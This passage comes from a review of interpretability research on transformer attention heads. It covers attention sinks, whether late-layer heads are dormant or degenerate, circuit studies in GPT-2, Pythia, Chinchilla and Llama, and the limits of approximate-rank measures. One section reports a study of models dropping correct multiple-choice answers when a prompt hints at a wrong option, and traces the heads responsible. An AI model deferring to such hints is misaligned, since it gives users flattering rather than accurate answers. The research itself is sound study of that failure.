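Guo and colleagues looked for the same sequence of events at full scale in OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose early and settled between 90 and 100 per cent. The sink tokens' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, becoming much smaller than those of other tokens. Guo and colleagues also appended 128 randomly chosen tokens to the same short text, one at a time, and the score from the added token to the sinks was nearly the same each time, as the small model predicts. However, they classify the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo as inconclusive.

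These measurements support the account of how sinks form, but showing that heads stay inactive until needed requires a head with a known trigger. The best example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. It attends almost entirely to sink tokens on Wikipedia samples, but on GitHub samples, which are mostly code, its attention spreads across the text in varied patterns. When Guo and colleagues set the head's value vectors to zero, prediction error rose substantially on GitHub and hardly changed on Wikipedia. They plot these changes but do not state their size.

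The intervention makes this much stronger evidence than the attention maps alone. On Wikipedia, however, both the attention pattern and the ablation would suggest the head is safe to delete.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head with a narrower trigger in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker has the smallest. The head therefore writes more when the previous token is an apostrophe, as the active-dormant account predicts. Barbero and colleagues did not remove this head, so the example shows that its output changes with the trigger but not how much the model relies on it.

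### A proof that softmax can make sinks necessary

Training could produce sinks even if a model had other ways to keep a head inactive. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task a sink is the only way, at least for a single head.

The task is an abstract version of what the heads just described do. Each sequence contains a start marker, exactly one trigger at a random position, and ordinary tokens. Every token carries a label for its type, and all except the start marker also carry random numbers as content. At the trigger, the head must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo judges a model by its worst error on any sequence, so a low average error is not enough.

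The theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error below $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random sequences. In other words, a head that solves the task well enough must give nearly all its attention to the start marker whenever it has nothing to do.

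The proof works by contradiction. The first position can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the start marker needs a value vector close to zero. Suppose the head leaves a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero. Their value vectors must then be close to zero too. But at the trigger, the head has to average these tokens. Take two sequences that differ in a single number carried by one token. The correct averages differ, but because the value vectors are close to zero, the head produces almost the same output for both, and at least one is wrong. The head must therefore keep its attention off the ordinary tokens until the trigger arrives.

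The argument does not apply to ReLU attention, because its weights need not sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a head whose scores are zero at ordinary positions, so it attends to nothing and outputs exactly zero. At the trigger, it gives every token except the start marker the same positive score, and dividing by the number of those tokens produces the average. This head solves the task perfectly without ever attending to the start marker. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed sinks and trained ReLU models did not.

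For networks with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer must have a sink at some ordinary position, without specifying which layer or how many positions. A trained model with four layers of four heads fits this weaker claim, since one head in its last layer has no sink although others do.

The theorem also depends on having one head per layer. Two heads can solve the task without a sink at ordinary positions if they attend identically there and have opposite value matrices, so that their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one head averages the text and the other attends to the start marker, which leaves the average intact. Real layers contain dozens of heads, so the theorem does not prove that any particular head in a language model needs a sink. However, this alternative requires two heads to match closely, and training apparently reaches a sink more easily, since every head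 in Ran-Milo's trained two-layer, two-head model developed one.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a benefit of sink attention that does not depend on triggers. They draw on Dong and colleagues' theorem that repeated mixing by attention makes tokens alike, and argue that a deep model sends attention to the first token to keep its tokens distinct. Sanyal and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, using the same theorem as background for a claim about degeneration.

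Their argument concerns how far a small change in one token spreads. Let $x_i^{(0)}$ be the initial vector at position $i$ and $x_j^{(L)}$ the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{A}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

where $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A path is a chain of positions $i, k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}, j$ along which the change can travel. Each $\bar{A}$ adds up the attention that all heads in a layer pay from one position to another, with a small extra term for the skip connection when the two positions are the same.

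A sink reduces the weight of these paths. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so changing a later token does not change the information that heads take from the first. If every head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, a path through three heads keeps $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent, of its former weight. More layers, more heads and longer texts all add paths, so Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

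The bound is limited as evidence because it treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also change where heads attend. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual effect can be small even when the bound is high. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through the layers. The change altered the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker.

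Another of their experiments weakens this result. They trained models of about 120 million parameters, some with the start marker always in first position. Removing the marker from one such model eliminated its sinks but also raised its validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a level at which the model barely works. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the extra spreading may be one symptom of a general breakdown, and the test cannot isolate the effect of the sink.

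The text-length experiment is cleaner because it does not alter the trained models. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on sequences of different lengths, always using 5 billion tokens in total. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the training sequences grew longer. Measuring on longer texts is unlikely to explain the rise, since Gu and colleagues found that a given model's measured sink rate tends to fall as its input gets longer. Barbero and colleagues also found more strong sinks in the larger models of the Llama 3.1 family.

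Their small models give less support to the stronger claim that sinks are necessary for good performance. A model trained without a start marker had first-token sinks in 65 per cent of its heads, and one trained with a fixed marker had them in 91 per cent. Their losses were practically equal, at 2.70 and 2.69. In another pair, trained so that tokens could not attend across document boundaries, the rates were 28 and 91 per cent and both losses were 2.67. Having many more first-token sinks did not visibly improve the loss at this size, although these figures would not include sinks on later tokens, and over-mixing may only become serious in deeper models.

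The over-mixing argument and the no-op argument also require different value vectors at the sink. A head can write nothing only if the sink's value vector is near zero. It can avoid mixing as long as that vector does not depend on the text, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the tokens as distinct as before. A head could therefore prevent mixing and still write a large vector at every position.

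### Sinks that write something

In their survey, Su and colleagues list two other kinds of explanation for sinks, one based on circuits that produce extreme numerical values and one that treats a sink as an implicit bias in attention. Both are compatible with the no-op account because they mainly describe how a sink forms. In a small model, Guo and colleagues removed the extreme residual-stream values by zeroing the first layer, and the next layer lost its sink. With plain gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm than Adam, sinks formed without the extreme values. So extreme values can help create a sink but aren't necessary for one.

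The no-op account competes with a hypothesis that Fesser and colleagues call broadcast. In this hypothesis, the sink has a value vector of ordinary size, and a head attends to it to write that vector at many positions. To show this can happen, they trained a two-layer model to pick out one token and add a transformed copy of it to every position. One layer learned to send most attention to the chosen token, whose value vector was as long as those of the other tokens. The attention map showed the same vertical stripe as a no-op sink, even though the head was distributing information to the whole sequence.

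Fesser and colleagues found both no-op and broadcast sinks in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In DINOv2-G, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector hardly changed the model's final representations, while zeroing a broadcast sink's changed them considerably.

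Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the corresponding value from a different image had a much smaller effect. The tested heads were therefore writing a vector that affected later layers but contained little information about the particular image. Neither side describes such a head well, because it is not dormant but does little processing of its input.

Language models may differ, because their causal masks limit what a first-token sink can broadcast. A fixed start marker has the same value vector in every text, so only a later sink, such as a full stop, could distribute information about the words. Guo and colleagues measured value vectors in layer 24 of OLMo, and their results favour the no-op account for that deep layer, but they averaged over all its heads, which could hide a few that broadcast.

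### The reply from the degeneration side and the missing triggers

Sanyal and colleagues respond to the sink explanation by arguing that attention has no structure beyond the sink. But the active-dormant account predicts this when a text gives the head nothing to do. In Guo and colleagues' model of the copying task, every token except the sink receives the same score at ordinary positions, even though the head has a function in the task. So finding even attention beyond the sink on ordinary web pages cannot distinguish a dormant head from a degenerate one. Finding structure on other kinds of text could, but Sanyal and colleagues measured ranks only on web text.

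A more practical argument that these heads have lost their function comes from a 16-layer version of GPT-2 Medium, which has no lazy layers and matches the loss of the 24-layer original. But average loss barely changes when a model loses a head that is rarely needed. If a head lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000, deleting it raises the average by 0.0001, which is too little to show in results given to two decimal places. Such a head also contributes very little to the model's overall performance, which limits what defenders of dormant heads can claim.

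The larger gap in the dormancy case is that a head with a sink may not have a trigger. Ran-Milo proves only that a head with a trigger needs a sink. Guo and colleagues' account of mutual reinforcement doesn't settle the question either, because their proof leaves out the trigger tokens' errors. The sink grows because the value vectors of ordinary tokens would disturb the prediction, which could also be true of a head that never developed a function.

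A useless head could keep its large value vectors throughout training. The gradient that reaches a token's value is proportional to the attention the token receives, so a head that settled on the first token early in training would get almost no signal to change its other values. The survival of large values is therefore not by itself evidence that the head uses them.

The case therefore depends on finding what triggers these heads, and few triggers have been found so far. Besides the head that responds to code, Guo and colleagues show two more in Llama 2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. One is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. The other is active on some texts and dormant on others, with no clear difference between the two sources. Guo and colleagues write that many heads behave this way, but three examples are too few to establish how many.

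The examples also come from the wrong part of the network for this dispute. All three Llama heads are in layer 16 of 32, and the apostrophe head in Gemma is in the first layer, whereas Sanyal and colleagues find most of their lazy layers in the second half of a model. To show that those layers are dormant, researchers would need to sample their sink heads at random and test them on code, mathematics and many languages as well as prose. They would then need to find that most of the heads stop attending to the sink on some of this text, and that removing them there harms the model's performance. A failed search would not prove that a head has no trigger, but each additional kind of text on which it remains inactive would weaken the claim that it has one.

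## The case from circuits that heads keep identifiable jobs

Guo and colleagues began with individual heads and looked for text that would activate them. Circuit researchers instead choose a task that a model can do and search for the heads that do it, so every head they find has at least one known trigger. Their studies range from toy networks to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the evidence is most complete for the small models.

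### A circuit for choosing between two names

The most detailed example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

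Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence of the same form. That sentence had three unrelated names, so it gave no clue to the answer. The replacement had a large effect for only a few heads, in the last layers. They then searched for the heads that feed those few, and continued back towards the input. This gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

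| Class | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and write a similar position signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the final "to", where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
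| Name movers | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads provide the clearest evidence that heads pass usable information to one another. They send two signals, one for the name that occurs twice and one for the place where it first occurs. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads, out of 144 in the model, with outputs from sentences in which the signals pointed to the wrong name. The rest of the network ran on the original sentence. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred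 "Mary".

Wang and colleagues also tested the name movers independently of their actual attention patterns, by calculating what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the head's output favoured most, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers therefore copy whichever name they attend to.

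Two of the three name movers are in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, and the third is in the eleventh. Across all classes, 15 of the circuit's 26 heads are in the last four layers, so depth alone doesn't prevent a head from having a precise job. Sanyal and colleagues classed those four layers as lazy, but they trained their own GPT-2 small and measured its ranks on web pages. Wang and colleagues studied the released model on sentences about two people. If the released model has the same low ranks on web pages, then a layer can look lazy on ordinary text and still contain the heads that determine which name comes next.

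### How much of the behaviour the 26 heads explain

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. The test left all the feed-forward networks in place, which the model needs: it could not do the task at all when those after the first layer were all removed.

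A circuit can score well on this measure and still be missing heads. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes, while the simpler one failed. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not say what the heads had in common. Some of the model's ability to choose the name must come from components they did not identify.

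Whether the listed heads affect the model's output matters more for the dispute over degeneration. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value once certain other heads were removed. That is a low threshold, and several heads barely exceed it. The evidence is far stronger for the name movers and S-inhibition heads than for the circuit's minor heads.

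The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. An inserted sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result is what the proposed mechanism implies.

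### Induction heads, from two layers to forty

The name task covers one type of sentence, but induction heads use repetition, which occurs in almost any text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, so at the next "Mrs" an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley".

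Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also holds a record of "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, has a query at the new "Mrs" that matches this record, so it attends to "Dursley" and copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies such heads by running the model on a sequence of random tokens that repeats in the same order. The model can't have memorised a random sequence in training, so a head that predicts the second half must be using the first.

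Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at predicting a text as it reads more of it. They measure this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the usual unit of loss) during a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. As expected, the models also became better at completing names that had already appeared, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

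Two events that coincide may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned parameter of the head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head needs only one layer, because each key already includes information from the previous token. One-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer context, showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than they did without the change.

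The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward networks, but the conclusion there is weaker because some of the learning may depend on interactions between heads and feed-forward networks, which removing a head also disrupts.

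Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, so they rely on the timing of the change and on examples. One head in layer 21 of the largest model copies repeated passages word for word. Another, in layer 7, attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. A third helps to sort pairs of words such as "purple snake" into categories, and gives about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. All three also pass the test with random tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for large models as medium and correlational. It is good evidence that induction heads exist in such models and do something there, but much weaker evidence that they account for most in-context learning.

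Induction heads also fit the idea of a dormant head well, since they have nothing to copy when the current token has not occurred earlier in the context. The repetition tests show what these heads do when there is a match, but not what they output otherwise.

The same head can also have different jobs in different tasks. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, the induction heads signal to later heads where the repeated name first occurred, instead of copying the next word. A label such as "induction head" therefore describes a head's behaviour on only one kind of test.

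### The same job in different heads

A circuit found at the end of training might not have been there if training had stopped at a different point. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this on the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 copies of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. They traced circuits for four tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Patching every connection in so many models would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much performance would fall if each connection carried the wrong information. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

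On the name task, Pythia models from 160 million parameters upwards use much the same method as GPT-2 small. For each step, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the heads they thought responsible and divided the effect by that of disrupting every component that could have contributed. At the last step, name movers and copy-suppression heads (which lower the logits of words that have already appeared) accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect, and the heads at the earlier steps generally accounted for more than half. These shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The circuits differ slightly between models. For instance, only the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

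The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it up. The model's task performance did not fall. Circuit membership was steadier in the larger models, but it could still change late in training.

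A model can keep a skill after one head stops performing it, so an inactive head is poor evidence that the model has lost anything. But particular heads evidently can lose a function they once had, which is part of what the degeneration side claims. The study measures when a head stops moving names, but not whether it then takes up another task.

Circuits also contained more components in larger models, with correlations between circuit size and model size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models have more heads, so a bigger circuit can still be a smaller share of the model. Two of the four tasks provide little evidence about attention. Choosing the right pronoun for a named person and making a verb agree with its subject are basic language skills, but they depend mainly on feed-forward networks, and the heads contribute little.

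### Circuits in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters

Many newer studies use models of the size that people run on their own hardware. In one of them, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied a common failure in which models give up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". They tested four types of hint: a user's suggestion, a false record of the model's own earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a solved example with the wrong label.

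They first replaced each head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many of the changed answers this reversed. They then did the same with the top eight heads together on other questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this restored the correct answer in 69 to 92 per cent of cases, pooled over the four types of hint, compared with at most 8 per cent for random sets of eight heads. In Llama, however, a fifth of the test cases had also been used to select the heads, so its figure may be slightly too high. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

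The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than a ranking alone, because a ranking would produce a top eight even if no head had a special role. In the two models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the selected heads also generalised to types of hint not used to choose them, reversing 60 to 98 per cent of the changes that each type caused. These heads have a clear function, but it makes the model's answers worse, so showing that a head does something does not show that the model needs it.

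Some of the heads, which Gupta and colleagues call readers, attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. Others, which they call writers, have a large effect but usually attend elsewhere. They tested whether the readers pass the letter to the writers, but only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three randomly chosen heads. So the evidence that these heads matter is considerably better than the evidence for how they work together. The circuit had only a modest role when models answered in their own words.

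The study also offers evidence on dormancy from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom follows hints when the question is in chat format. On questions where a chat-trained model follows the hint, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's rate from 22 to 69 per cent. Patching six of the reader and writer heads undid about half of the changes the dialogue caused. No weights had changed, so the earlier text must have activated these heads.

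A small amount of training had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 200 general assistant examples, none with hints. It then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, and the eight heads found in Meta's chat version of Llama accounted for 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers. However, the pretrained model's rate was probably low before fine-tuning partly because such models often fail to answer correctly in chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a hint to change. The experiments also measure the heads' effect on the answer, so they can't establish that the heads wrote almost nothing before fine-tuning.

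Patching shows where a signal has its effect, which may not be where training stored the skill. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Weight Patching*. They copy one head's query and output weights from an instruction-tuned model into its pretrained base model, then measure how far this restores an internal direction they associate with following an instruction. On their account, early-layer components carry much of what training changed, middle-layer heads collect the signal and pass it on, and later components turn it into a response.

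Consistent with this, when Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained weights of their reader and writer heads into chat-trained models, the models followed hints about as often as before. The difference between the pretrained and chat-trained versions must lie mostly in other weights, which change what reaches these heads. A head that passes on a signal still has a job, but it may depend entirely on other parts of the network for that signal.

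Tracking the contents of boxes requires several heads to work in sequence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. They used path patching to trace the answer through four groups of heads. One group in the early layers links an object to its box. Two groups in the middle layers pass on the object's position in the list, and a group in the later layers uses that position to find the object and raise its logit.

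Tang and colleagues traced the circuit separately for objects in the opening description and for objects that arrive through a "put" instruction. The two circuits shared many heads in the later stages but very few in the early ones. Even so, when they swapped activations between the circuits one group at a time, the early heads were the most interchangeable. The model had apparently learned to do the same linking job with different heads for each way of saying where an object is. They found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B.

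A test set made only of descriptions would therefore give little reason to keep the early heads that handle "put", much as Wikipedia samples gave little reason to keep the Llama head that responds to code. Here, patching connects both sets of heads to a correct answer.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest model in these studies is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They focused on how the model finds the letter of the right answer, rather than how it knows the answer. Smaller models in the same family could not find the right letter. The table gives their accuracy when scored on the letter and on the text of the answer, where guessing would give 25 per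 cent.

| Chinchilla model | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's letter answers slightly understated its knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability to answer by letter appeared only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. The newer models that Gupta and colleagues tested support this explanation, since they handle such questions at 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues' result therefore shows that heads in a larger model can gain a function missing from smaller models in the same family, but not that only very large models can have heads for this job.

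Because the logits are essentially a sum of the components' outputs, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate each component's direct contribution to the correct letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward networks supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. To test these 45 components, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced their outputs with those from another question with a different answer. The model then gave the second question's letter, with most of its usual accuracy and confidence on that question.

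This experiment confirms that the 45 components control the answer and that later layers don't cancel their effect. The result is less surprising because the researchers chose the components that write most of the answer. The experiment tests the components together, so it doesn't prove that each of the 32 heads matters.

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads into four loose groups. Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, such as A, whichever answer is right. Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters. The last group, in the late layers, may strengthen information that is already there. The sorting multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so attention to a token from which a head writes nothing did not count.

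The correct-letter heads can find the right option's letter only after other heads supply information about which option is right. The most important of these is a head in layer 24, which attends to the text of the right option and carries the information to the end of the prompt. This head contributes little to the logits directly, but patching it has a large effect, most of which passes through the correct-letter heads.

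Lieberum and colleagues then tried to identify what the correct-letter heads look for. They reduced each head's queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without losing performance on the usual questions. The three dimensions seemed to encode an option's place in the list, from first to fourth. This result describes which features the head uses, and a head with such simple queries can still have a varied attention matrix.

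That explanation held when the researchers changed the punctuation or removed the introduction, but only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The simplified heads then recovered between a third and a half of the effect on the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the whole model did badly and the correct-letter heads contributed almost nothing. These heads respond to something between an option's position ("the second option") and its label ("the letter B"), which the researchers could not describe more exactly.

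Several other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the researchers patched them one at a time. On questions where the answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 components alone made the right answer less likely. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that other components may compensate, but they did not test this. They also left most of the circuit's earlier stages unexplored. The study is good evidence that some heads in a 70-billion-parameter model do a recognisable job, but it offers only a rough, incomplete explanation of how the model finds the letter.

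### What the search for circuits leaves out

These researchers all chose tasks where they could expect to find a circuit. Wang and colleagues picked the name task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn and that earlier work had already explained in other models. Lieberum and colleagues kept only the six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla did especially well. These choices are sensible for studying a mechanism, but they make the results a poor sample of what heads do in general. A head that contributes a little to many predictions, or has no function, would be unlikely to appear in any of these studies.

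The prompts are narrow as well. Lieberum and colleagues say they have no evidence of what the heads they studied do on ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues found their circuit on prompts built from 15 sentence templates. Wang and colleagues also ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages, which preserved whatever the templates had in common, so a head that only helps the model to expect a name would not count as part of the circuit. A head's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it is idle.

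The dispute is mainly about the second half of the network, but GPT-2 small is the only model here whose best-supported heads are clearly in its last few layers. The heads that Lieberum and colleagues discuss individually are between layers 19 and 40 of Chinchilla's 80. In Tulu-3-8B, a chat model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the first of Gupta and colleagues' readers is in layer 16 of 32 and the main writer is in layer 17. Heads in later layers may have equally definite jobs, but these studies give much less evidence of it.

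Each circuit contains only a small share of the model's heads. The name circuit includes 18 per cent of those in GPT-2 small. The 32 heads in Chinchilla are 0.6 per cent of its 5,120, and the eight in Llama-3.1-8B are 0.8 per cent of 1,024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each study had its own cutoff for including heads, but all are well below half. These studies show that some heads work, which is enough to refute the claim that attention in large models has generally lost its function. They leave open whether most heads work, because a model in which nine heads out of ten were useless could still have produced every result for the larger models.

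Finding more circuits would explain more heads only if those circuits involved different heads. Accounting for every head in Llama-3.1-8B would take 128 non-overlapping circuits of eight heads each, and many more if circuits share heads. The evidence on sharing is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that four apparently separate biases depend on mostly the same heads, and induction heads are used in several unrelated tasks, but the box-tracking circuits used new heads for what looked like the same job. If most new tasks use the same few heads, the unexplained majority will start to look idle. Continuing to find new heads would instead suggest that researchers have not yet tried the right tasks.

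## Whether a near rank-1 attention matrix means an idle head

Circuit studies leave most heads unexplained, and many of the unexplained heads could be near rank-1. In a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters, Sanyal and colleagues found that about 500 of the 1,024 heads had an approximate rank close to 1 on C4, a collection of web text. Nearly all heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink by Gu and colleagues' test, so low rank is a stricter condition than having a sink. If low rank shows that a head is idle, about half of the heads Sanyal and colleagues measured do nothing on web text, but the count is much weaker evidence of this if busy heads can also have a rank of 1.

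### What approximate rank leaves out

The calculations here follow from the definition of approximate rank and do not come from a published study. Take a text of 100 tokens and a head that always puts its whole attention on a single token. From $100-k$ positions it attends to the first token, and from the other $k$ positions it attends to $k$ different tokens. Each squared singular value then equals the number of positions that attend to a particular token:

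$$\sigma_1^2 = 100-k, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \dots = \sigma_{k+1}^2 = 1$$

These add up to 100, so the strongest pattern holds at least 90 per cent of the total whenever $k$ is 10 or less. The head has an approximate rank of 1 even if it does something different at every tenth token.

| Where the head attends | Squared singular values | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| The first token, from all 100 positions | 100 | 1 |
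| The first token from 90 positions, ten different tokens from the rest | 90 and ten 1s | 1 |
| The first token from 50 positions, fifty different tokens from the rest | 50 and fifty 1s | 41 |
| The previous token, from every position (the first attends to itself) | 2 and ninety-eight 1s | 89 |
| The first token, except from the last position of a 15-token prompt | 14 and one 1 | 1 |

The previous-token head has by far the highest rank, although it attends to its target by position, regardless of which words are there. Rank measures how varied a head's targets are, so a high rank doesn't show that a head responds to the text. Previous-token heads can still be useful, since induction heads depend on them.

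The last row resembles a name mover in GPT-2 small. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover only has to attend to "Mary" from the final "to". The sentence has 14 tokens, or 15 with a start marker. If the head attends to the first token from every other position, its attention matrix has a rank of 1 even though the head supplies the correct name. The rank would also be 1 if the head attended to "John" and supplied the wrong name, because the singular values do not depend on which token receives the attention.

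Real heads usually divide their attention, and squaring the weights makes the smaller ones count for even less. Suppose a head gives 75 per cent of its attention to the first token and 25 per cent to the previous token, at every position. The squared weights have a ratio of nine to one, so the strongest pattern holds just over 90 per cent of the total and the rank is 1. If the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the previous token still contributes more than three times as much to the head's output as the first token. The head would therefore be copying information forward at every position.

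Averaging over texts can also conceal activity. The last four layers of Sanyal and colleagues' GPT-2 Small have an average MaxRank of 1.22, and since no layer can score below 1, none of the four can exceed 1.88. A head with a rank of 1 on 99 excerpts and 80 on the hundredth would average 1.79, so it could belong to one of these layers. A MaxRank of exactly 1 rules this out, because every head must then have a rank of 1 on every excerpt. But the sample contains only 10,000 tokens, so a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in it. Short excerpts are especially likely to miss the activity of induction heads, which have nothing to copy until a token recurs.

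The rank does show that heads in the lazy layers of GPT-2 Medium and Large concentrate on one token in ordinary web text. These layers keep their low ranks even at a threshold of 95 per cent, where a head with a rank of 1 can attend elsewhere from at most 5 positions in 100, or give other tokens up to about 19 per cent of its attention at every position. But a low rank cannot establish that the remaining attention has no effect.

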